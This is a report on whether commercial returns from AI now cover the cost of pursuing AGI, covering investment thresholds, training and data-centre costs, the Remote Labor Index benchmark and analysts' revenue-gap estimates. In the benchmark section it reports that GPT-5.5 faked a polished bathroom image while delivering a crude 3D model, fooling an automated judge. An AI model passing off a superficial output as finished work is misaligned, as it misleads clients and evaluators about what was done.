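# Whether commercial returns have removed the economic barriers to artificial general intelligence

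## What it would mean for AGI to face no economic barrier

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies are trying to build it, which is expensive. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field that drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated the computing cost of one leading training run at about $500 million and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

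Whether companies keep paying bills of that size depends partly on what the finished models earn. Some writers hold that AI now earns, or promises, enough that money is no longer an obstacle to AGI. Others reply that the income does not cover the cost, that competition will eliminate the profit, or that chips and electricity will run short at any price. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "no economic barrier", which can mean at least four things. It can mean that a company can afford the next model, that it expects to profit from that model, that its existing AI income can pay for it, or that its AI speeds up its own improvement without needing more and more outside help. A company can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

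### What counts as AGI, and what counts as a barrier

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a lower threshold, roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, requires a system to do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. An AI at the median would be worth less to an employer than one that outperforms professionals, so any estimate of AGI's commercial value depends on the definition used.

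Some definitions of AGI include a financial threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions one based on generating $100 billion in profit. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI once defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most commercially valuable work and returns about $100 billion to early investors. That clause was defunct by April 2026, when the programmer Simon Willison traced its history. A profit test is no use in this report because enough profit would produce AGI by definition.

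Company announcements are also a poor guide to whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported objections from Australian specialists, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observed that the term has drifted from its technical origins. By the stricter standard, AGI has not yet been achieved. In an October 2026 update, 80,000 Hours reported that the best models could complete tasks of about three hours in programming, AI research and computer security with an 80% success rate. Most office jobs involve longer and messier work.

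An incentive barrier exists when those who could fund the next step towards AGI would gain too little from doing so. For example, a model might cost $10 billion and be matched by competitors within weeks, so that customers never pay enough to cover the bill. The money and the method would both exist, but nobody with the money would have a reason to spend it. Other obstacles are technical or physical. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to make a model keep learning from its work as a new employee does, and more funding would pay for the search without guaranteeing that they find one. A physical obstacle is the limited supply of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML is the only company that makes them, and 80,000 Hours estimates that even at maximum output it might allow world chip production to grow by only 20 per cent a year from 2029.

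In practice these obstacles overlap. When chips are scarce, developers face a physical limit as a higher price, and a high enough price will eventually bring new factories. Genewein and colleagues group investment, chips, energy and data-centre sites under one entry in their list of possible bottlenecks. A rough test for telling the obstacles apart is whether a bigger reward for success would remove the obstacle within the period in question. If it would bring in the funds, and only funds are missing, the barrier is one of incentive.

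### What the money buys

Most of the money goes on computation, or "compute". Training compute is used to create a model. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Inference compute runs the finished model each time someone uses it. Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays before selling anything, while the cost of inference rises with use. A model's income has to cover inference before it can repay the cost of training. The division has become a little less clear since developers found that models answer better when they compute for longer before answering, which lets customers buy extra performance when they use a model.

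Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centres. This spending can far exceed the cost of training a single model. 80,000 Hours estimates that a training run with about a thousand times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would cost about $6 billion and use a cluster of chips that costs about $60 billion. The cluster also trains other models and serves customers, so only part of its cost belongs to any one model. But somebody has to finance the full $60 billion, and people who call the next model cheap are often counting only the $6 billion.

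Developers spend more on each model because of scaling laws, which are measured regularities linking a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it. Historically, each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain across many tests. If nothing else changed, each further gain of the same size would cost ten times as much as the one before, and would have to be worth ten times as much to justify the price. Scaling laws relate compute to test scores or prediction error, not to what customers will pay.

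Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Genewein and colleagues also account for cheaper hardware, and conservatively assume that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Both a developer and its rivals can therefore repeat last year's achievement much more cheaply.

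### Four thresholds

The names below are working labels rather than established terms.

- The affordability threshold is the point at which some organisation could pay for the next large step out of an ordinary budget.
- The commercial threshold is the point at which the expected private return on the next step exceeds its full cost.
- The self-financing threshold is the point at which income from existing AI pays for developing its successor without new outside capital.
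- Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up through its own feedback, with no growth in outside inputs.

The oldest of these claims is that companies can afford to develop AGI. In 2020, Andy Jones argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook. This claim is also the weakest, since a company can afford a project and still lose money on it.

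A company can be past the commercial threshold and still well short of the self-financing one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and stressed that the figures were stylised. A model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so over its life it makes $2 billion. In that same year, the company spends $10 billion on training the next model. Its spending comes to $11 billion against $4 billion in revenue, so it has to raise $7 billion elsewhere. The new model is still an excellent investment if it earns in the same proportion as the old one.

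The gap would close if training costs grew more slowly. On the same figures, each dollar spent on training a model returns three dollars after inference costs, which is enough to fund a successor that costs up to three times as much, but not one that costs ten times as much. Amodei expects the growth in training costs to level off eventually, and the same margins would then leave a surplus.

Real models may do worse than the stylised one. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated that OpenAI made about $2 billion after inference costs during the four months in which GPT-5 was its flagship. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, so on those figures GPT-5 did not repay its development. Building it may still have been worthwhile, because the commercial threshold concerns expected returns and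 because, as Sevilla and colleagues note, the research carries over into later models and a strong model attracts customers and investors. Whether a developer meets the commercial threshold can therefore depend on a judgement about how much of that carry-over to credit to one model.

The thresholds need not be passed in a fixed order. Google could pay for a model out of its advertising profits while expecting to lose money on it. A developer with a large AI income could spend all of it on a successor that never recovers its cost. That developer would be self-financing without having passed the commercial threshold for that successor. Self-sustaining acceleration concerns the pace of progress and need not involve profit. AI running on chips its owner has already installed might find better algorithms, and whether progress then sped up would depend on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

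### The investment rule

A developer that passes the commercial threshold has satisfied a simple inequality. A step is worth funding when

p × s × V > C

Here p is the chance that the step works, V is its value to users, s is the share of that value the developer keeps, and C is the full cost, including the cost of capital (the return that lenders and shareholders require). All amounts are present values, so income counts for less the later it arrives. This is ordinary investment appraisal, except that it treats revenue as V multiplied by s, because a product can be very useful and still earn its developer very little.

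If C is $10 billion, p is one half and s is one tenth, V must exceed $10 billion ÷ (0.5 × 0.1), which is $200 billion, or twenty times the cost. If competition cut the developer's share to one twentieth, the requirement would double to $400 billion. Delay also raises the requirement. If capital costs 15 per cent a year and the income takes three years to arrive, users would have to get about $304 billion of value at that point to match $200 billion now.

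The return on a step should be measured against what would happen if the developer did nothing, which would usually put its existing income at risk. Patel suggested to Amodei that a company that stopped training new models would profit for about two months and then lose its margins, and Amodei agreed that training the next model is part of the business. The return on a step therefore includes the existing income it protects. This makes the inequality easier to satisfy for each company alone than for the industry as a whole. Three developers might each have good reason to spend $10 billion to avoid losing customers to the other two, yet together increase total customer spending by less than $30 billion.

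Most arguments about AI investment are each about one term of the inequality. People who doubt that present methods can master long, ill-defined work, where nobody can quickly check the answer, are arguing for a low p. Bengio and colleagues report that many enterprises struggle to adopt AI successfully, which bears on V. The dispute over s is about commoditisation, in which rival products become interchangeable and prices fall towards cost. Amodei expects three or four firms with distinct models to keep decent margins, much as in cloud computing; Patel replied that few technologies spread as fast as advances in AI algorithms. Questions about chip prices, electricity and the patience of investors concern C. Physical scarcity raises C if it makes chips more expensive, but if no sum will buy the chips in time, the step cannot be taken and the inequality does not apply.

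The terms are also not independent. AGI would presumably have a vast V, but Amodei conceded that if AI models could themselves build AI models, that ability might spread through the whole economy and leave no company with an advantage to charge for. In that case, s could collapse as V rose sharply.

### Why funding does not settle when AGI arrives

The inequality applies to the next step, and nobody knows how many steps remain. If AGI needed five successive breakthroughs, and each attempt at one took a year and had an even chance of success, reaching it would take ten years on average, even if every attempt were worth funding. Physical limits could add to the delay. 80,000 Hours accepts that large technology companies can afford a $10 billion training run and that AI revenue is already about enough to pay for one. It also expects that compute growth could drop from at least threefold a year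 to about 50 per cent a year, so that two years' worth of progress would take three to five. The author's own estimate of the chance of AI with transformative effects in the next few years is roughly 40 per cent, but it moves by 25 points depending on the day.

Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030 and treat all of them as plausible. The scenarios range from a stall, in which AI still needs substantial human support, to systems that match people at cognitive work. A stall could come from a fall in investment, but also from diminishing returns from larger training runs or a lack of new algorithms, and generous funding would not rule out either of those. For comparison, Bengio and colleagues cite the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

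Calling AGI inevitable is an even stronger claim, because governments could restrict the work after an accident, a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and companies might find that narrower products pay better than general ones. An incentive barrier also would not make AGI impossible, because states sometimes pay for projects that no company could justify to its shareholders, as the United States did with the Apollo programme.

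## The case that the threshold has been passed

### Jones's arithmetic

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, Jones warned that AI might be in an "overhang", a period in which people already have the means to build a far more powerful system but have not done so because nobody has realised it would work. He expected GPT-3 to make people realise this and to prompt projects a hundred times larger within months.

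Jones's argument rested mostly on comparing the cost of a larger model with what big technology companies were already spending. GPT-3 had cost around $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. A hundred times as much compute would cost $500 million at the same prices, and Jones allowed $1 billion or more. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, a total of about $120 billion, which Jones rounded to $100 billion. His $1 billion estimate was about one per cent of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion in a single funding round for a technology that Jones thought was much further from market.

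Jones also thought the price could fall a long way. The $5 million estimate assumed chips that cost $10,000 each and ran well below their top speed. Spreading the chips' cost over a year gives about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second for one day. Consumer graphics cards could in principle do the same work for $25. He doubted that anyone could reach that figure, since GPT-3 would otherwise have arrived much sooner. But it suggested that $1 billion might buy something closer to a thousand times GPT-3 than a hundred.

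Jones then listed seven constraints that might limit scaling before the money ran out. Research on scaling laws suggested that the trend could break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once, and the computation required rose with the square of the length. A model a thousand times larger would need some 10 trillion tokens of training text, which he thought a determined company could collect. He was less sure that 500,000 chips could be wired together; GPT-3 had needed the equivalent of 500 running for a year. Several simultaneous projects at a hundred times GPT-3's scale might also use up Nvidia's supply, and new production would take longer than a few months. Running the larger model might cost $2 a page, still cheap compared with a human writer. Competitors might drive profits towards zero,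 but he doubted that this would matter much while so many human-run systems remained to be replaced.

If a thousandfold increase produced a model that was "obviously superior to humans over a wide range of economic activities", Jones expected ordinary investors to fund further increases until the largest models took a substantial fraction of world output. If the model did not obviously rival people, he expected progress to fall back to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement. A further thousandfold increase would cost about $1 trillion. He thought existing markets could not raise that much, though a state might, since the Apollo programme had taken a comparable share of American output.

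Jones said that large technology companies had passed the affordability threshold for a hundredfold step and perhaps a thousandfold one. He left open whether anyone would pass the commercial threshold for the steps after that, which he thought depended on what the models could do.

### What was missing was belief

One reader of the post asked why Google had not already done this if it was so cheap. Google had invented the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, and might have trained something larger in secret. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that as far as he could tell there was no secret model, because Google's two AI laboratories did not believe in scaling. He said Google Brain was too practical and short-term to take on expensive, speculative projects. He said DeepMind expected to reach AGI by working out the brain's functions one module at a time, and felt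 no hurry because it had Google's money.

OpenAI had neither DeepMind's headcount nor its secure funding. Branwen described its strategy as a start-up's bet that simple methods, applied to ever larger networks, would keep producing new abilities. Each success would attract money to buy the compute for the next. Competitors could copy the method for a sum that was trivial to them, but they lacked "the courage of their convictions", which he thought no amount of money or hardware would fix.

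Branwen made the same point about cost in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3. He estimated that models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network; GPT-3 had 175 billion) would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Even scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold would cost at most a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. Yet he doubted that many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race.

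In terms of the investment rule p × s × V > C, Branwen was describing funders who put p close to zero. Another exchange under Jones's post shows how much the decision to invest depended on p. A reader asked whether there was not at least a 30 per cent chance that Google was right to hold back. The reply granted the 30 per cent and said that anyone who believed it should still spend a billion dollars on the other 70, because success would produce a trillion-dollar technology. Even if the developer keeps only one per cent of that value, the expected return is 0.7 × 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $7 billion. For someone who puts p at one in a thousand, the expected return is $10 million, far less than the billion dollars spent.

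Disbelief of this kind is an incentive barrier, because a funder who wrongly expects failure withholds money just as one who rightly expects a loss does. But evidence can remove this barrier quickly without any change in costs, and bad news can bring it back.

### How the forecast did

Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill". He said that by "months" he had meant eighteen at most, and he now thought a hundredfold increase within that time was very unlikely. He still thought AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but said that convincing the people who held those budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought".

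The closest match to Jones's hundredfold model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, 32 months after his post. Figures from 80,000 Hours imply that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, roughly 64 times the approximately 3.14 × 10²³ that GPT-3 took. GPT-4 came late, fell somewhat short of a hundredfold increase, and was not made by Google or Facebook, the companies Jones had named.

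He had been too cautious about cost. The final training run for GPT-4 probably cost about $40 million, eight times the compute bill for GPT-3, and by that estimate each calculation had become about eight times cheaper. In 2020 he thought a billion-dollar training run was possible, and Bengio and colleagues now expect the next generation of models to cost roughly that much to train. The technology companies could have paid for such a run all along.

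Some of his other worries also proved smaller than they looked. GPT-4 used about 230,000 petaflop/s-days, more than twenty times the amount of compute at which he had feared the scaling law would fail. The supply of text matters less now that developers can have a model attempt, say, 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions verified as correct, and train the next model on them.

Branwen's forecast held for about two years. When asked in 2022 whether the sceptics had changed their minds, he said that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling, DeepMind faster. He now thought organisation was the bigger problem, because neither laboratory seemed able to turn its research into products the public could use, and researchers kept leaving for start-ups. His doubt about an arms race has proved wrong, since Google, Microsoft and Meta are each spending tens of billions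 of dollars on data centres for larger models.

Jones was right about what companies could afford but wrong about how soon they would spend the money. Anyone who argues today that some rich company or government will surely pay for the next step is also inferring willingness to pay from ability to pay.

### The argument in 2026

People who make the case today can point to customers, which Jones could not. They argue, roughly, that AI already sells, that better AI sells into more markets, and that several developers are paying for improvements independently of one another. If one of them failed, they say, a richer company or a state could take its place, and the eventual prize is a large share of the world's wages. Some advocates also call full automation inevitable, but these premises concern only money. Most of them appear in the 80,000 Hours article, which also sets out the case against.

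Customers pay for the leading AI models at a rate of about $100 billion a year. 80,000 Hours treats revenue as the measure of progress hardest to game, because companies do not keep paying for tools that fail to help them. Buyers' opinions have also changed quickly. In January 2026, the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said that AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences and was garbage after that. By May he was saying that AI agents (systems that carry out long chains of steps using software tools) did in hours or days what had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance weeks or months. Still, sales prove only that the product has some value to users. A developer can sell below cost for as long as investors allow it, and some customers are running trials they may not renew.

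The argument depends more on the claim that each improvement opens new markets. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a twenty-step job only about 12% of the time, which is too unreliable to sell. At 99% per step, it completes the job about 82% of the time. A modest technical gain can therefore make an unsaleable product useful, and the next gain makes longer jobs feasible. On METR's tests of programming and similar work, the length of task that models can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. Some customers can buy extra computation instead of waiting for the next model. For a crucial engineering problem, even $1 million of extra computation would be a bargain.

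However, developers have improved their models fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much paid work has no such answer. If coding is half of a software engineer's job, an AI that makes it ten times faster only about doubles the engineer's output. The rest of the job is deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues. If models stay weak at that kind of work, developers will run out of new markets once AI has taken over the checkable tasks.

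The premise about rivals describes a real change since 2020, when scaling depended heavily on one small company's conviction that it would work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI now all build large models, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which reproduced many results of OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. No single board or group of investors can stop the work by losing interest. But these developers are less independent than they appear. They use broadly similar methods, so if those methods fail, all of them will be set back at once, and nearly all of them depend on chips from one manufacturer in Taiwan. Competition may also take away the profits they hope for.

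Other funders could step in. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made profits of $100 billion, $88 billion and $62 billion in 2024, so any of them could have paid for a $10 billion training run out of that year's profit. A state could also pay for one. Jones's experience is the first reason to doubt that they would, since companies with this kind of money ignored a much cheaper opportunity for years. The cost of training is also rising. 80,000 Hours estimates that companies are already building clusters able to train a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute in 2028, and that another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars. The three companies' combined profits were $250 billion. Such a funder might therefore be able to pay for the next step but not the one after it, unless AI income had grown enormously by then.

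The argument depends heavily on the size of the prize, which can justify spending even when success is unlikely. White-collar workers receive wages worth about 25 per cent of world output, or very roughly $25 trillion a year. Suppose a developer sees a one per cent chance of automating all that work and expects to collect one per cent of the wage bill if it succeeds. Its expected income is 0.01 × 0.01 × $25 trillion, or $2.5 billion a year. If that income began next year and lasted indefinitely, it would be worth about $17 billion today at a 15 per cent cost of capital, more than enough to justify a $10 billion training run. If the income began five years later, it would be worth only about $8 billion today, too little to justify the run.

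Today's wage bill is also a poor guide to what anyone could charge for doing the same work by machine. Employers pay those wages because people are scarce, so the price should fall once software can do the job cheaply. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and suggests that AI which replaced $25 trillion of labour might bring in $10 trillion or less. Most of the difference would go to customers. Developers would still have to pay for every step of development, including the ones that fail.

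These premises would fail together. If better models stopped opening new markets, rivals would have less reason to keep spending, a rescuer would find little worth saving, and the prize would be further away. It therefore matters how much more paid work the newest models can do than their predecessors.

### A test on real freelance work

The most direct measurement comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built with the data company Scale AI. The researchers bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects after several rounds of checking. Each project has a client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the work a professional delivered. The jobs include architecture, product design, video animation, game development and data analysis.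 The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

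In October 2025, Manus scored 2.5%, the highest of the six agents tested. Measured by price, it earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The agents' failures were often basic. Some submitted an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Evaluators marked nearly half of the six agents' deliverables as poor in quality and more than a third as incomplete. The agents did better at editing audio, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

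At the roughly fourfold yearly growth in training compute that 80,000 Hours reports, a thousandfold increase on GPT-3 takes about five years, so leading models should have reached the scale Jones specified by around 2025. But the best agent failed on 97.5% of these projects, so the models did not meet his condition for further investment, which was that they be "obviously superior" to people across a wide range of paid work. Funders invested anyway, paying for what they expected the next models to do and for a narrower set of uses, such as programming, in which existing models already sold well.

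Over the next thirteen months, the best score rose more than sixteenfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Part of Fable 5's gain came from giving agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised drafts and sent them back for revision. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

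That strongly supports the premise that improvement opens markets, at least for work of this kind, but developers can't use it to predict which markets will open next. When the Center for AI Safety sorted the July results by how long each job had taken a person, the models did no worse on the long jobs than on the short ones. They could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they still failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

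The July tests also showed why the human evaluators matter. The researchers built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it then credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 18.8% when people gave it 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to catch this.

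The index leaves out a good deal of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They note that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work. Even the projects they kept are tidier than most jobs, because someone has already worked out what the client wants and put everything needed into one folder, which employees often have to do themselves.

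A smaller test from November 2026 is closer to ordinary employment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two named in the title, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result fits the view that a model can do many commissioned pieces of work and still be a poor replacement for an employee.

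The automation rate also doesn't measure whether using the AI saves money. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had used the full allowance, each acceptable result would have cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, compared with the $633 that the average freelancer charged. At a success rate of 41.3%, the cost would be about $363, which is below the average price but above the median of $200. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the actual AI cost per acceptable result was lower, but these figures leave out the client's time. Evaluators in the original study took 11 minutes on average to judge a piece of work alongside a professional's version, which a real client would not have. Mazeika and colleagues do calculate a saving, which they call "autoflation", but they count the AI's cost only on projects where it succeeds, while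 a client would also have to pay for the failures.

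## The case that returns do not cover the cost

The companies that own AI chips pay for them in advance, while clients pay for an AI agent's work one job at a time. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts capital expenditure by five hyperscalers at $1.1 trillion over the past five years, with analysts expecting another $5.3 trillion by 2030. Several economists doubt that customers will pay enough, soon enough, to justify this spending. They accept that AI is useful and that the companies can afford to build it, but argue that the data centres it runs on are still well short of the commercial threshold.

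### A gap of nearly $1 trillion

Economists Bernstein and Cummings of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research made this case in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (September 2026). They estimated that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX had spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in AI revenue.

They take the spending as given and work out how much revenue would justify it, discounting later income. To break even, the companies must recover the spending plus their cost of capital, which requires $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years. To match the return on their existing businesses, they need $3.8 trillion. The period is short because technology companies generally expect AI chips to earn revenue for only five or six years, after which they write the chips' value down to zero.

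On this calculation, AI revenue has to reach $520 billion to $850 billion in 2027. That is roughly three to four and a half times the 2026 estimate, which implies an estimate of about $180 billion. Excluding "circular" revenue, which comes from sales where one party owns part of the other, raises the requirement further.

In the Axios article *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, Peck (2026) described the requirement as a tripling or quadrupling of AI revenue in each of the next ten years. In the original, revenue has to rise that much only in 2027. Tripling ten times would multiply revenue by about 59,000, and revenue that started at $180 billion would exceed today's world output by the sixth year. One such rise would be enough to cover the spending so far, because revenue that reached $520 billion in 2027 and then stayed flat would total $3.1 trillion over six years, comfortably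 above the break-even requirement.

The original also makes a puzzling claim that AI revenue must grow 13 to 45 times in six years. Thirteen times $180 billion is $2.3 trillion in a single year, almost as much as the companies need over all six years to break even. The multiple must use a different base, and the dollar totals are safer to rely on.

The trillion-dollar gap is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites a Goldman Sachs count of $633 billion in AI capital spending for 2023 to 2025. If that count is comparable with the $1.2 trillion total, nearly half of the total must date from 2026, and equipment bought this year has had little time to earn anything. But comparing revenue with capital spending leaves out running costs, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The Federal Reserve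 (2026) adds that hyperscalers' spending totals include non-AI equipment, and that their growing use of leased data centres makes the totals harder to interpret.

Bernstein and Cummings make a stronger case about future spending. The six companies are forecast to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion in AI revenue over ten years. The lower figure is about as much as these companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years. Starting from $180 billion a year, AI revenue would have to grow by about 35 per cent a year for a decade to total $13.1 trillion, and by about 41 per cent to total $18.7 trillion. The growth rates needed are somewhat higher than these, because most of the revenue would arrive late in the decade, when it is worth less.

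Bernstein and Cummings doubt that customers will adopt AI fast enough. In 1900, electricity supplied only five per cent of mechanical power, and it took another 30 years to reach 80 per cent. Factories gained most only after people worked out how to rearrange them around electricity. Cummings told Peck that he expects "trillions of dollars of profits" from AI in the end, "but just not in this super-accelerated timeline". If adoption takes 30 years, the chips bought in 2026 will have worn out long before most of the profit arrives.

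### How fast chips have to pay

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that earn the same amount each year and are then worthless. The cash margin it needs each year, meaning revenue minus running costs, is

M = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where K is the purchase price, r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life of the chips in years. With a 10 per cent cost of capital and a five-year life, M is about $26 billion. Of that, $20 billion a year recovers the purchase price and the rest pays investors for the use of their money. If running costs take 40 cents of every dollar of revenue, leaving a 60 per cent margin, the company needs about $44 billion in revenue a year.

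| Life of the chips | Cash margin needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 billion | $67 billion |
| 5 years | $26 billion | $44 billion |
| 8 years | $19 billion | $31 billion |

The life of the chips affects the revenue needed more than interest rates do. Peck points out that Bernstein and Cummings assume no meaningful rise in the cost of capital, although interest rates are going up. But if the cost of capital rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the revenue needed on five-year chips would rise only from $44 billion to $50 billion. Cutting the chips' life to three years would add $23 billion.

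If customers take a year to arrive and the chips earn nothing until then, the amount the company needs rises to $58 billion in each of the four remaining years. The formula also assumes that a chip earns as much in its last year as in its first, which is optimistic when better chips keep arriving. If the cash margin shrinks by a fifth each year, it has to start at about $38 billion instead of $26 billion.

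David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimates that roughly $750 billion of hyperscaler spending in 2026 will need about $1.5 trillion in customer revenue over the equipment's life, according to interest.co.nz. That ratio of revenue to spending is similar to the one in the five-year example above, which would require $1.65 trillion.

### Goldman's lower bar

Goldman Sachs published calculations in the same month that sound far less alarming, partly because they use a weaker definition of "break even". 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026) reports that the bank's analyst Ryan Hammond put the break-even requirement at about $300 billion of AI revenue a year. A separate Goldman study gives almost the same figure for a return of zero, where the companies recover what they spent but their investors earn nothing on their money. Even so, Peck reports that the hyperscalers' AI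 revenue is still below Goldman's break-even point.

The study's main case requires a 15 per cent return on the $1.73 trillion that the same six companies are due to spend in 2026 and 2027. 赵 sets out the calculation in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*. About 70 per cent of the money goes on chips and other computing equipment, which Goldman writes down over five years, and 30 per cent on land and buildings, which it writes down over fifteen. Depreciation is therefore $276 billion a year. The companies also need about $164 billion a year in profit before tax, and running costs are roughly $34 billion. To cover all three, they need about $475 billion in revenue a year, or $1.42 trillion over 2028 to 2030.

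This is below even the low end of what Bernstein and Cummings require for 2027, although Goldman's figure covers more spending. One reason is that Goldman applies the 15 per cent to an average year's spending, $863 billion, rather than to the full $1.73 trillion. This is defensible because an asset that loses value steadily is worth, on average over its life, about half its purchase price. But a 15 per cent return on the full amount would raise the three-year requirement to about $1.9 trillion.

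Goldman also assumes that electricity, staff and maintenance take only about seven per cent of revenue, leaving a cash margin of 93 per cent. That margin might suit a company that only rents out machines, but one that sells finished AI services also has to pay for software, support and sales. At the 60 per cent margin used in the payback example, generating the same $440 billion of cash a year would require about $730 billion in annual revenue.

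Goldman's result depends just as much on how long the chips last. If they last three years instead of five, yearly depreciation rises from $276 billion to about $438 billion, and the three-year revenue requirement again approaches $1.9 trillion. A valuation model in 华尔街见闻's *从故事到估值* is also sensitive to equipment life. In its neutral case, shortening that life from four years to just over three removes about 70 per cent of the value of the hyperscalers' and model developers' AI businesses.

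### Where the $6 trillion comes from

The consultancy Bain & Company puts the AI revenue needed much higher, at $6 trillion a year. According to *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026), Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and assumes that capital expenditure should be about 25 per cent of revenue, which gives the $6 trillion. Bain thinks consumer and business markets for AI could together be worth up to $1.8 trillion by then, so $4.2 trillion would have to come from new markets such as robotics, autonomous vehicles and drug discovery.

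The spending forecast is close to Goldman Sachs's baseline of $1.6 trillion for the same year, which is inferred from expected chip sales. The 25 per cent ratio of capital expenditure to revenue is more questionable. If the ratio were 50 per cent, the required revenue would fall to $3 trillion. The payback example gives a similar figure. If companies spent $1.5 trillion every year on chips that last five years, they would have five years' purchases in service at once and need about $3.3 trillion in yearly revenue to cover them. That is still nearly twice what Bain expects from existing markets.

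Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the revenue required in 2030 at $2 trillion a year and the shortfall at $800 billion. Over twelve months, Bain's estimate of the required revenue tripled and its estimate of the shortfall grew fivefold.

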